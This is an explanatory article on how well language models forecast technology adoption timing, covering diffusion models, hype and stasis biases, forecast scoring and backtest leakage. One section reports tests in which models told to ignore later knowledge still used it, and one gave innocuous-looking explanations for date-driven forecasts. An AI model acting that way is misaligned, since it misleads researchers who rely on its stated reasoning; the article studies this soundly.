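# Are language models calibrated forecasters of technology adoption timing?

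## How technologies spread and how people misjudge the timing

Forecasting the adoption of a technology means estimating how many people will start using it and when. Carmakers need these estimates before they build a battery plant, and governments need them before they promise a subsidy. Many people now ask large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, for these forecasts, and the models give a year or a probability. A typical question is in what year half of the new cars sold in Germany will be electric.

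An adoption milestone is a stated, checkable level of use, such as electric cars making up half of new car sales, and forecasters predict the date it will be reached. The question "When will electric cars take over?" doesn't specify a level, so two forecasters who answer it with 2030 and 2045 may not disagree about anything. Even a good milestone needs details, such as whether plug-in hybrids count, and whether one month above 50% is enough or the whole calendar year must average it. Small changes in wording can move the date by years. Half of new sales comes well before half of the cars on the road, because cars stay in use for a long time.

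### Invention, launch, use and growth

Forecasts of when a technology will arrive often fail to distinguish four things. Invention is the first working example, and market launch is the first sale. The level of use is the share of possible users who have the technology at a given moment, and the speed of growth is how fast that share is changing.

A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about the next. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) retell two cases from the sociologist Everett Rogers in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of the mathematics of adoption. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto built the Alto, by Rogers' account the first personal computer, but never made it a commercial success. Apple later succeeded with the Macintosh. August Dvorak's 1932 keyboard has a better layout for typists than QWERTY but has never caught on.

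The gaps between the stages are long and vary widely. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis on forecasting energy technologies, cites a finding that successful ones took between 15 and 70 years to get from prototype to impact, with a median of 35. These figures leave out technologies that never succeeded, so the typical invention does worse. Once a technology is spreading, its speed is no easier to guess from general principles. In the studies Wagenvoort reviews, cars took 12 years to go from 10% to 90% in replacing horses, while synthetic fibres took 58 years to cover the same range.

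The speed of adoption alone does not determine when a technology will reach a given share either. Wagenvoort notes that the electric share of car sales has been doubling every two years. At that rate, a share of 12.5% would reach 50% in four years. If growth slows along the way, as it does on the usual S-shaped adoption curve, the same starting share and early speed give about five and a half years.

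Availability can also be mistaken for use. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, fitted growth curves to several technologies and found that mobile phones, personal computers and electric vehicles all started slowly, while language AI grew rapidly from the beginning. But for language AI they counted the people whose language is covered by at least one ready-to-use conversational model. A company can add many languages at once without gaining users in most of them, so the missing slow start may be a result of the measure rather than people's behaviour.

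### The diffusion curve and the Bass model

A technology's diffusion curve shows the share of possible users who have adopted it over time. The curve is usually a stretched S that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off near some ceiling. Rogers explained the shape by differences between people. A few innovators adopt first, followed by early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and finally laggards.

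In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, turned this description into an equation that forecasters still use. Write F for the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted. Then

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

The first bracket is the fraction still to adopt. The second is the rate at which they do so, and it has two parts. The innovation parameter p is the pull that works on people whatever others do, such as advertising or curiosity. The imitation parameter q measures how much stronger the pull becomes as more people own the product. A third number, m, is the size of the market, meaning everyone who will ever adopt, and the number of owners at any time is m times F. If nobody owns the product at the start, the equation has an exact solution:

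F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Sales peak at time ln(q/p)/(p + q).

If every household eventually bought a gadget with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, which are ordinary values for consumer durables, 3.6% of households would own it after one year. Sales would peak a little after six years, with ownership at 46%, and ownership would reach 50% at about six and a half years.

Now suppose the ceiling is lower. The table shows three sets of parameters that produce almost the same early sales.

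| Households that will ever buy | p | q | Owners after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 6 years | Half of all households own one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.030 | 0.380 | 3.6% | 8.5% | 15.1% | 44% | after 6.5 years |
| 60% | 0.050 | 0.400 | 3.6% | 8.4% | 14.5% | 36% | after 8.5 years |
| 45% | 0.067 | 0.417 | 3.6% | 8.3% | 14.0% | 32% | never |

After three years the rows differ by about one percentage point, which would be hard to detect with an ordinary household survey. Yet in one row the milestone is three and a half years away, and in another it is never reached. Early sales depend on p and m mostly through their product, so a large market with a low p looks like a small market with a high p until the curve bends. By then, much of the adoption one wanted to forecast has already happened.

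*Beyond S-curves* (2022), a paper on forecasting technologies with neural networks, describes the same dilemma. Curves fitted to early data are too uncertain to be useful, and by the time the data support a reliable fit, most of the growth has already happened. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), which models the switch to new kinds of car, goes further and holds that estimating how long diffusion will take requires data from beyond the curve's inflexion point, where growth stops accelerating.

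Wagenvoort used simulations to test whether the errors from fitting an S-curve to early adoption data cancel out. Each simulation generated artificial data from a known S-curve with random noise and fitted a curve to only the first part, with 10,000 runs for each length of record. The estimated growth rate was about right, but the estimated ceiling was too low on average and the inflexion point too early. This bias could persist even with 30% of the curve observed. So a forecaster who has no prejudice against new technology and simply fits the standard curve to the first years of data will tend to forecast a levelling-off that comes too soon. Wagenvoort notes that the simulation leaves out the price shocks and policy changes that affect real adoption.

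The thesis also offers a partial remedy, a method that uses the common features of 120 historical growth curves to constrain the forecast for a new one. Its forecast ranges were well calibrated when tested on the past, meaning that outcomes fell inside them about as often as they should. For world solar output in 2050, the method gives a median of roughly 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range from 13 to 470. That range spans a factor of 36, even though solar already supplies a noticeable share of the world's electricity.

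Before a product launches, there are no sales to fit, so the forecaster has to borrow p and q from an earlier product, ask experts, or reason from the product's attributes, such as its price and how much buyers must change their habits to use it. Langrené and colleagues describe models of the last kind in which p and q vary with a country's culture. A forecast by analogy depends mostly on which analogue the forecaster chooses. Wagenvoort finds that solar panels spread between 2010 and 2020 much as mobile phones had, and phones took 15 years to reach half the population. Earlier changes in the world's main energy sources took 40 to 100 years. An analyst in 2010 could have defended either comparison, but a forecast based on energy sources would have been wrong by decades.

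### Solar power: too little, too late

Hype bias is a systematic tendency to forecast adoption too early or too high. Stasis bias is the opposite tendency, to forecast it too late or too low, or to expect no change. If error is the predicted date minus the actual date, hype bias produces negative errors and stasis bias produces positive ones. Any single forecast can miss, so it takes a run of misses in the same direction to show a bias.

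Solar power is the best-known case of forecasts repeatedly expecting too little change. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes scenarios for each energy source in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that in the 2018 edition's baseline scenario, annual additions of solar capacity declined steadily until 2035. Additions grew instead, and the IEA counted 605 gigawatts (GW) of new capacity worldwide in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

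The 2018 edition followed the same pattern as the others. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a blog post about a chart that the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has updated for years, describes that pattern: each new edition raised its starting point to match what had just happened, then drew a roughly flat line from there. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University examined every edition from 1993 to 2022. They wrote in pv magazine that the agency got total energy demand largely right but projected far too little solar growth. Even in the scenario with the most solar, from 2022, annual additions peak at 657 GW in 2040, while the world installed 593 GW in 2024. The three have long argued for much more solar in energy scenarios and are hardly neutral, but comparing the agency's projections with actual installations doesn't depend on their own models.

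Cost forecasts were wrong in the same direction, which probably explains part of the problem, because energy scenario models use costs to determine how much of each technology gets built. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year.

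According to the German broadcaster DW, the IEA defends its record by saying that critics have "a common misconception about the purpose of the Outlook", which presents scenarios, not forecasts. This is partly right, because a scenario shows what follows from stated policies, and if governments then adopt stronger ones, the gap between scenario and outcome is not a forecasting error. But the agency also issues short-term forecasts, and it has revised those upward too. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) found that the agency's forecast of wind and solar growth for 2021 had risen by nearly 40% in a year, partly because the pandemic had done less damage than the agency feared, and that such upward revisions had gone on for a decade.

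Solar forecasts do not always need raising. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extended the previous thirty years' growth of 42.5% a year and arrived at solar supplying 20% of the world's energy in 2027, though it presented this only as an extrapolation. Solar will not reach that share by then, since it supplied a little over 8% of electricity in 2025 and electricity is only part of energy use. The IEA's 2025 *Outlook* has additions averaging 540 to 650 GW a year up to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. This resembles the agency's earlier flat projections, which were too low, but it may prove more accurate. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), using a higher industry count, reports that growth in annual additions slowed from 85% in 2023 to 12% in 2025, and that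 2026 was on course for the first contraction in over twenty years.

### Hydrogen and cultured meat: too much, too soon

Green hydrogen is made from water with renewable electricity, in machines called electrolysers. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, *Nature Energy*, 2025) tracks 190 projects scheduled to open in 2023. In 2021, developers had announced 4.3 GW of capacity for that year. The total fell to 2.6 GW in 2022 and 1 GW in 2023. Developers finished 0.3 GW on time, 7% of the 2021 figure. The equivalent share for 2022 was 6%.

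Most of the rest was still officially planned, which bears on whether the error was one of timing or of substance. Of the capacity that developers had announced by 2021, 86% was late and 14% had disappeared from the project database. Even among projects that had a final investment decision or were under construction in 2022, only 8% of capacity opened on schedule. Odenweller and Ueckerdt mention the energy crisis and rising interest rates as possible reasons, and say it will take some more years to tell whether 2022 and 2023 were exceptional. Meanwhile, the capacity announced for 2030 nearly tripled in three years to 422 GW, 97% of which was still at the concept or feasibility study stage.

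These figures describe supply. Completing an electrolyser is more like launching a product than reaching a level of use, and a shortage of committed buyers was one cause of delay. An announcement is also an unusual forecast, because the developer may be hoping it will attract the subsidy needed to build the project.

Dullaghan's *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021) gathered 273 dated predictions about cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells without slaughter. Most came from producers and a few from researchers. By January 2022, 90 had come due. Ten were right, and the other 80 all overestimated how much cultured meat would be on sale. Some of the ten were right only on a generous reading. One source had said in 2010 that "at least another five to 10 years" would pass, which fits many possible dates. The first sale took place in December 2020 at a private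 club in Singapore, where two dishes of partly cultured chicken nuggets cost 23 Singapore dollars and the maker lost money on them. A forecast of "on the market by 2020" was therefore correct, but gave little indication of when people would eat cultured meat regularly.

Dullaghan warns that the sample is not systematic and that few of the predictions carried a probability, so nobody can measure their calibration. Counting only predictions that have come due also biases the tally towards overoptimistic ones. For example, a 2018 prediction that cultured meat would match the price of ordinary meat in 2021 counts as a failure, while one made the same year for 2040 is not yet counted. But this bias hardly explains a tally of 80 against none, especially as few of the predictions still open looked more than five years ahead.

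The direction of error in these three cases seems to depend on how widely the technology was already used, though three cases cannot prove it. Hydrogen and cultured meat had barely launched, and forecasters overlooked how long it takes to get a first plant running or bring costs down. Solar panels were already selling in volume, and forecasters underestimated compound growth. A popular version of this idea is Amara's law, that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The kind of technology probably matters too. Odenweller and Ueckerdt point out that solar panels are small, identical units made by the million in factories, whereas most of a hydrogen plant has to be designed for its site, and large custom-built projects almost always run late.

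### Who puts a date on it

All three records attracted attention because the forecasts were bad. A fair test includes every forecast that a method or institution produced, and the large tests of that kind cover statistical rules more than people. Way and colleagues tested about 6,000 cost forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and found errors about as large as the method predicted. That result is impressive, but it concerns costs, not adoption. Wagenvoort's 120 curves do track growth in use, but the collection includes only technologies with a complete S-curve, so the rule has never been tested on technologies that failed to spread widely, such as the Dvorak keyboard.

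A similar filter affects published opinion. Commenting on Dullaghan's figures, the futurist Anders Sandberg suspected a "publication bias" in technology predictions, because pessimists either think the technology impossible or irrelevant and don't answer the question, or find their own long timescales too uncertain to state. People who expect cultured meat never, or only in some vague later century, have no date to give and no product to promote. The average published date is therefore earlier than the average belief, even if every forecaster is sincere. Many also have a stake in the technology. Another commenter observed that companies may need optimism to attract money and staff, so we should expect most of their predictions to fail.

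Sceptics who make specific forecasts can also be wrong. Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* reports low forecasts from a panel surveyed in 2022. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* summarises two later reviews, by an economist and a biologist, which found those forecasts probably too low. The reasons they gave included a small panel that never discussed its answers and an error in the units. The dispute remains open because the milestones are decades away.

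### What a language model might inherit

A large language model is a computer program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers set those numbers by training the program to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, and then train it further to give helpful answers. The information in its answers comes mainly from that text. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in early 2023 has no record of the hydrogen plants that failed to open that year, unless someone includes the news with the question or connects the model to a search engine.

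The texts a model is trained on contain biases towards both hype and stasis. Press releases and articles based on them are full of optimistic dates, and people who would have said "never" are underrepresented, which ought to push a model towards hype. Official outlooks, which are long, authoritative and often quoted, underestimated the growth of solar for decades. The training cutoff may also push a model towards stasis. When a technology doubles every two or three years, nearly everything written about it describes a much smaller industry than today's, and a model that mistakes the last level in its data for the current one will start its forecast too low.

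*Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), which describes a language model tuned on texts about energy, includes an answer that forecasts a level of solar capacity the world had already reached. The answer puts China's capacity at 325.6 GW at the end of 2022, about a third of the world's, which implies a world total of roughly 1,000 GW. A few sentences later, it has world capacity reaching "several hundred or even thousand gigawatts" within the next decade or so. The total was about 2,800 GW by the end of 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). This single answer shows that the error can happen but not how often, and the phrase may be left over from an older document.

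Language models may inherit these biases, and the experiments in the following sections test parts of that hypothesis. But the training texts also include Hoekstra's chart and Dullaghan's tally, so a model might have learned the corrections along with the mistakes, or might overcorrect and add a decade to every company's date. Later training, in which developers reward cautious and balanced answers, could affect its forecasts more than anything in those texts. And if the direction of human error depends on a technology's stage, a model that copied people would be too early on some technologies and too late on others. Its average error would then be near zero and would hide both biases.

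## Scoring a forecast of when, and testing it on the past

An average can hide both biases, so a tester has to score each forecast separately, including the probability the model gave it, and needs enough outcomes to compare the forecasts with. Scoring forecasts and finding enough outcomes are both harder for dates than for ordinary yes-or-no questions.

### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

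A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Testers check this by grouping forecasts into bins, for example all those between 25% and 35%, and comparing the average probability in each bin with the share of its events that happened. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each bin:

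ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_b − f_b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, N is the total number, p_b is the average probability in the bin, and f_b is the share of its events that happened.

Expected calibration error (ECE) uses absolute values, so it can't distinguish hype bias from stasis bias, which differ only in the direction of the error. On questions such as whether half of households will own a product by 2030, a forecaster with hype bias gives probabilities above the true frequencies, and one with stasis bias gives probabilities below them. Testing for either bias requires keeping the sign of the error. ECE also requires many questions. In a bin of ten independent forecasts of 30%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an average gap of 11 percentage points between the forecast and the observed frequency by chance alone.

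A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine forecasting, for each of 100 cardinals, whether he will become the next pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to be chosen. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is more informative but has worse calibration, because one of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% rather than the forecast 10%.

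The uninformative forecaster lacks sharpness, which is how far a forecast concentrates its probability on particular outcomes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as forecasts that are as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. The Brier score measures both calibration and sharpness. It is the average over all questions of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the conclave example, the informative forecaster scores 0.0085 and the uninformative one 0.0099.

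The Brier score is also proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster favored the correct outcome, gives no incentive to report the exact probability, because a correct 51% counts as much as a correct 99%.

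However, Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 questions about coin-flip events and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good on the coin flips scores about 0.1, and so appears better. For the same reason, anyone who answered no would score very well on a test full of questions such as whether flying taxis will carry a tenth of commuters by 2028.

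### A forecast as a range of dates

The question "When will half of households own one?" has a date for an answer, and a sensible forecast spreads its probability over many dates. A forecaster can express this as a rising curve F(x), the probability that the milestone arrives by date x. Testers commonly score such a curve with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If the milestone arrives at date t, then

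CRPS(F, t) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ t])² dx

The term 1[x ≥ t] is 0 for dates before the milestone and 1 from then on. It is the correct answer to the question "Has it happened by date x?", and F(x) is the forecaster's probability that it has. The squared difference between the two is a Brier score. The integral adds up these scores over every possible x, giving a result in years. If a forecaster names one date with certainty, the difference is 1 for every date between the forecast and the outcome and 0 elsewhere, so the CRPS is the size of the error.

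Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that a milestone arrives by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2033, and the milestone arrives in 2031. Its three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04. Calculating a CRPS also requires probabilities for the years in between and at both ends of the curve, which the model did not give. The table fills the gaps with straight lines, starting from 0% at the end of 2026 and reaching 100% at the end of 2035, and replaces the integral with a sum over years.

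| By the end of | Probability | Has it happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | no | 0.010 |
| 2028 | 20% | no | 0.040 |
| 2029 | 35% | no | 0.123 |
| 2030 | 50% | no | 0.250 |
| 2031 | 60% | yes | 0.160 |
| 2032 | 70% | yes | 0.090 |
| 2033 | 80% | yes | 0.040 |
| 2034 | 90% | yes | 0.010 |
| 2035 | 100% | yes | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.72 years |

A forecaster who named 2030 with certainty would have scored 1 year, and one who named 2033 would have scored 2. If the milestone had arrived in 2036, the model's score would have been 3.72.

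The CRPS doesn't show the direction of the error either. The model's median date is 2030, a year before the outcome, so its signed error is minus one year. Over many milestones, about half should arrive by the model's median date. If far fewer do, the model has a hype bias, and if far more do, it has a stasis bias.

The late end of the curve can change the score a lot. If the model's last 20% meant "never", as it might for a product that only 45% of households will ever buy, every year after 2033 adds another 0.04 to the score, without limit. If the tester stops counting at 2050, the score is 1.39 years, nearly twice the figure in the table, for the same three answers. So a tester has to ask the model explicitly about "never" and choose the last date before seeing any results.

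### When the technology has not arrived

Many of the milestones people care about have not been reached when someone wants to score the forecast. At the end of 2029, a tester in the example above would know only that the date is later than 2029. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Leaving out these cases restricts the sample to technologies that arrived early, and this truncation makes even a good forecaster seem to predict too late.

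Testers have two standard ways to include those cases. The first is to compute the CRPS only up to the scoring date. By the end of 2029, the questions for 2027, 2028 and 2029 all have the answer no, and the model's error so far is 0.17 years. The second comes from survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what has been observed so far. This is the probability of the arrival year if the milestone has arrived, or the total probability of all dates after the scoring date if it has not. The model gave those later dates 65%, so it scores ln 0.65, or −0.43, where closer to zero is better. A forecaster who had been 90% sure of arrival by the end of 2029 would score −2.30.

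Neither method can supply information that doesn't exist yet. If a milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, forecasters who said 2060 and forecasters who said "never" both have perfect scores. A short test on slow technologies therefore favours forecasters with a stasis bias until the milestones start to arrive.

### Coherence across dates

Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2032, so the probability of "by 2032" cannot be lower than the probability of "by 2030". A language model can break this rule when it answers each question in a separate conversation, because neither answer constrains the other. Paleka and colleagues describe current models as "not very consistent".

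Suppose a model gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. A trader can make a guaranteed profit from a bettor who buys and sells at those odds. The trader sells the bettor a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, and buys the equivalent 2032 ticket from the bettor for 45 cents. This puts the trader five cents ahead. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel out. If it arrives in 2031 or 2032, only the trader's ticket pays, and otherwise neither does.

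Asking the model to cover all the dates in one answer should prevent most such mistakes. A tester can also sort the probabilities into rising order afterwards, which never raises the sum of their Brier scores. If the milestone comes in 2031, the Brier scores of the two answers above add up to 0.55, and swapping the two probabilities lowers that sum to 0.45.

The same logic applies across milestones. A tenth of households must own a product before half of them do, so the probability of reaching a tenth by any given date must be at least as high as the probability of reaching half. A product also can't reach either level before its first sale. Testers can run these checks today on forecasts for 2050 because they don't need to know the outcomes, but forecasts that pass may still be wrong by decades.

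### How answers leak into a backtest

Waiting for outcomes takes too long for most purposes, so researchers use backtests, in which a model forecasts as if from a past date and the tester already knows what happened. This works only if the outcome isn't available to the model. Xu and colleagues distinguish parametric leakage, where the outcome was in the training data, from feature leakage, where it is in the material given to the model for the task. The wording of the question can also reveal the answer.

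Asking only about events after a model's stated knowledge cutoff may not prevent parametric leakage. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, and they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. They concede that the model could have guessed, since newspapers were discussing the visit in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or counting only events after the model's release.

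How much this matters for technology is uncertain. *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (2026) tested whether models could pick out, from 100 candidates, the earlier technologies that a new one depends on. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, models typically did 0.02 to 0.06 better on papers published before their cutoff than on later ones. The gain is modest, but the task concerns what an invention requires, and a famous adoption date is probably much easier to memorise. Finding no sign of memorisation for recent products also doesn't rule it out for older ones, a limit that *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) acknowledges for its own cutoff check on a model's product ratings.

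Search engines can also leak later information, and these leaks are harder to see. Many forecasting systems look up news before answering, and in a backtest the tester restricts the search to pages from before the forecast date. But publishers update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even correctly dated pages can reveal later events, because today's search engine selects which ones appear. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned articles about American electoral procedure, an association few people would have made before the US Capitol riot on January 6, 2021.

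Hindsight also affects which questions a backtest includes. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a yes could not have been confirmed by 2025. A model given this question in a 2025 backtest can therefore infer that the answer is no without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. Questions that researchers generate from old news reports have a related problem, since newspapers mostly cover things that happened. In one such set, simple classifiers answered over 80% of the questions correctly by using shortcuts in the questions.

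Adoption questions are especially prone to this. From the question "In what year did half of US households own a microwave oven?", a model can infer that half eventually did. A tester who writes fifty such questions will think of microwave ovens and mobile phones, but probably not of products that sold badly and vanished. A model could then score well by predicting that every product catches on. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by now. They say these flaws make published results hard to trust, but they have no proof that the flaws inflated any of them.

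### Asking a model to forget

A researcher who wants to test a current model on old events can instruct it to ignore everything after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (2026), by Alexander Eliseev and Sergei Seleznev of Russia's central bank, presents a way to check whether models follow this instruction. They asked models to forecast US interest rates, inflation and economic growth a year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the real date, for example 15 May 2005, along with the interest rate, growth and inflation at that time. The other gave the same figures but put the date at 15 February 2030. Both told the model to use no knowledge of the world from after May 2002. A model that followed this instruction would have only the figures and some general economics to go on, so its two sets of forecasts should be similar.

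They repeated this for 80 quarterly dates between 2005 and 2025 with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1), sampling 100 answers for each version. All three models failed for all three economic variables, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The gaps were widest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. When the November 2008 figures carried their real date, the models' answers mostly identified the start of a recession and forecast low growth and low inflation. When the same figures were dated 2030, the answers put more emphasis on the risk of rising prices.

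In a second test, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the permitted cutoff to the forecast date, as an ordinary backtest would, and all three models failed again. Qwen3, asked to act as a forecaster in August 2008, based its inflation forecast partly on "the sharp drop in oil and commodity prices in late 2008 and early 2009". DeepSeek-V3.1 often made different forecasts for the two dates while giving explanations that contained nothing suspicious, so reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable check.

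A model might react to the date for reasons that have nothing to do with memory. To test this, Eliseev and Seleznev allowed all knowledge up to August 2025 and varied the fake date up to 2035. The forecasts shifted a little, and Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season, but in most cases these shifts were much smaller than the gap in forecasts between real and fake dates. They caution that failing the test is a strong warning sign, but not proof, that a model is using forbidden knowledge, and that a model could use such knowledge and still pass.

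The second test was also meant to detect a bias that remains even when no outcome leaks. A model's training data covers the circumstances of 2008 in detail, from policy debates to the mood of the markets, but will cover those of 2028 far less when someone asks it for a forecast then. Its accuracy on past events therefore overstates how well it will forecast future ones. This surely applies to technology too, since a model asked to forecast electric car sales as if it were 2015 has been trained on thousands of articles about the industry in that year.

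Adapting the fake date test to adoption would take some work. Interest rates look much the same in any decade, but a prompt saying that a fifth of households own a mobile phone in 2030 would not be believable. To make the date believable, the tester would have to remove the product's name, which would also remove most of what the model is supposed to reason about.

### OracleProto: cutoffs and a filtered search

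Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe *OracleProto*, a testing system from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications that controls what information reaches a model instead of relying on the model to follow instructions. The system uses a question only if the forecast date falls after the model's knowledge cutoff and before the outcome. The model can search the live web, but the system sets a date limit that the model can't change. Another language model then reads each search result and removes those that contain information from after that date. This second model doesn't see the question or the answer, so its choice of which results to keep can't give hints.

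Ma and colleagues ran 27 model configurations on 300 multiple-choice questions about events in 2026. Separately, they gave four models the same questions under different search conditions. Without search, the models scored between 41 and 45 out of 100. With date limits and a content filter they scored between 56 and 61, and with date limits alone they scored 72 or 73. Removing the content filter raised scores by 12.65 to 16.35 points, more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 configurations.

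Leakage explains only part of that gap, because the filter discarded more than half of the search results, including legitimate ones such as published schedules for coming events. In an audit of 10,000 results that passed the filter, only 137 (1.37%) contained facts from after the cutoff. For one question, about a race in Monaco, the search results included a race report dated on the last permitted day.

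OracleProto set the forecast date just one day before each outcome, and the models chose between answers without giving probabilities. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model is calibrated, let alone whether it can date a milestone ten years away. The system's admission rule also limits how far the horizon can be extended, because a model with a cutoff in early 2026 has less than a year of later events to test it on. Developers have been moving cutoffs closer to release dates, which leaves even less.

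### Models trained only on old text

A backtest over decades needs a model that was never trained on text written after the forecast date. Several groups now train such models from scratch. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, built a series with a separate version for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a similar series, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces one that goes back to 1999, which leaves more than two decades of later history for testing.

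These models are weak by current standards. The best 2024 version from Kelly and colleagues averaged 58% on seven standard tests of reasoning and comprehension, against 69% for an unrestricted model of the same size. Both are far smaller than the models people use for forecasts, so an inaccurate date from such a model might reflect its size more than any bias in its training text. The models have mainly been used in finance so far, and Kelly and colleagues tested theirs by building share portfolios.

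Other groups have trained models on much older text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on English text from before 1931. The team calls it a "vintage" model, a term from AI researcher Owain Evans, whose talk *Vintage Large Language Models* discusses using such models for forecasting. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, trained on text from before the First World War. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of old Polish, lists several more, including Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

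There is little evidence of what these models would predict about later technology. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. The improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for TypewriterLM, while a modern model showed none. These results suggest that the cutoffs mostly work, but they are a poor measure of foresight, because a description can be improbable just for containing new words. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* criticises the talkie announcement for not giving enough evidence to reproduce the experiment.

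The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* reports the closest thing to a technology forecast, a single anecdote. When asked about the world of 2026, talkie described a Europe criss-crossed by iron railways, with steamships linking London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so the model forecast slower ships than those of its own time, much as EnergyGPT forecast a level of solar capacity that the world had already passed. Perhaps the many older books in talkie's training data outweighed the recent ones. One answer can't establish a stasis bias, but it suggests that a model may treat a time well before its training cutoff as the present.

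A model trained on old text can also contain information from after its cutoff. Talkie has information about Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a periodical that the library catalogue had dated by its first volume. In their test on historical events, no model correctly recalled more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, even under lenient marking. But TypewriterLM recalled only about 20% of the events before its cutoff, so it would recall few later events even if text about them had leaked into its training data.

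Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether a vintage model could come up with inventions made after its cutoff, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935. That would test the model's ability to invent rather than its ability to forecast adoption. Asking a model about products it has never heard of is no better as a test. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that, when asked about the internet, replied in flawless official prose about manufacturing quotas.

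A more useful test would ask about products that were on sale but still rare at the training cutoff. Electric refrigerators fit that description in 1930, and a researcher could easily ask talkie when half of American households would own one and compare the answer with the census. The test would also need to include failures, such as the passenger airship. No one seems to have published such a test.

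### What a backtest and a live test can establish

A bad result in a backtest is stronger evidence than a good one, because the model's training data may include the outcomes. Accurate dates for past milestones may reflect forecasting skill or just recall. If the dates are consistently too late even though the right ones could have been in the training data, recall is very unlikely to be the cause, and the bias is probably larger for technologies whose outcomes the data doesn't cover. Leakage can also distort calibration. A model that partly recalls outcomes but hedges might give 70% to events that happen 95% of the time, and so appear underconfident.

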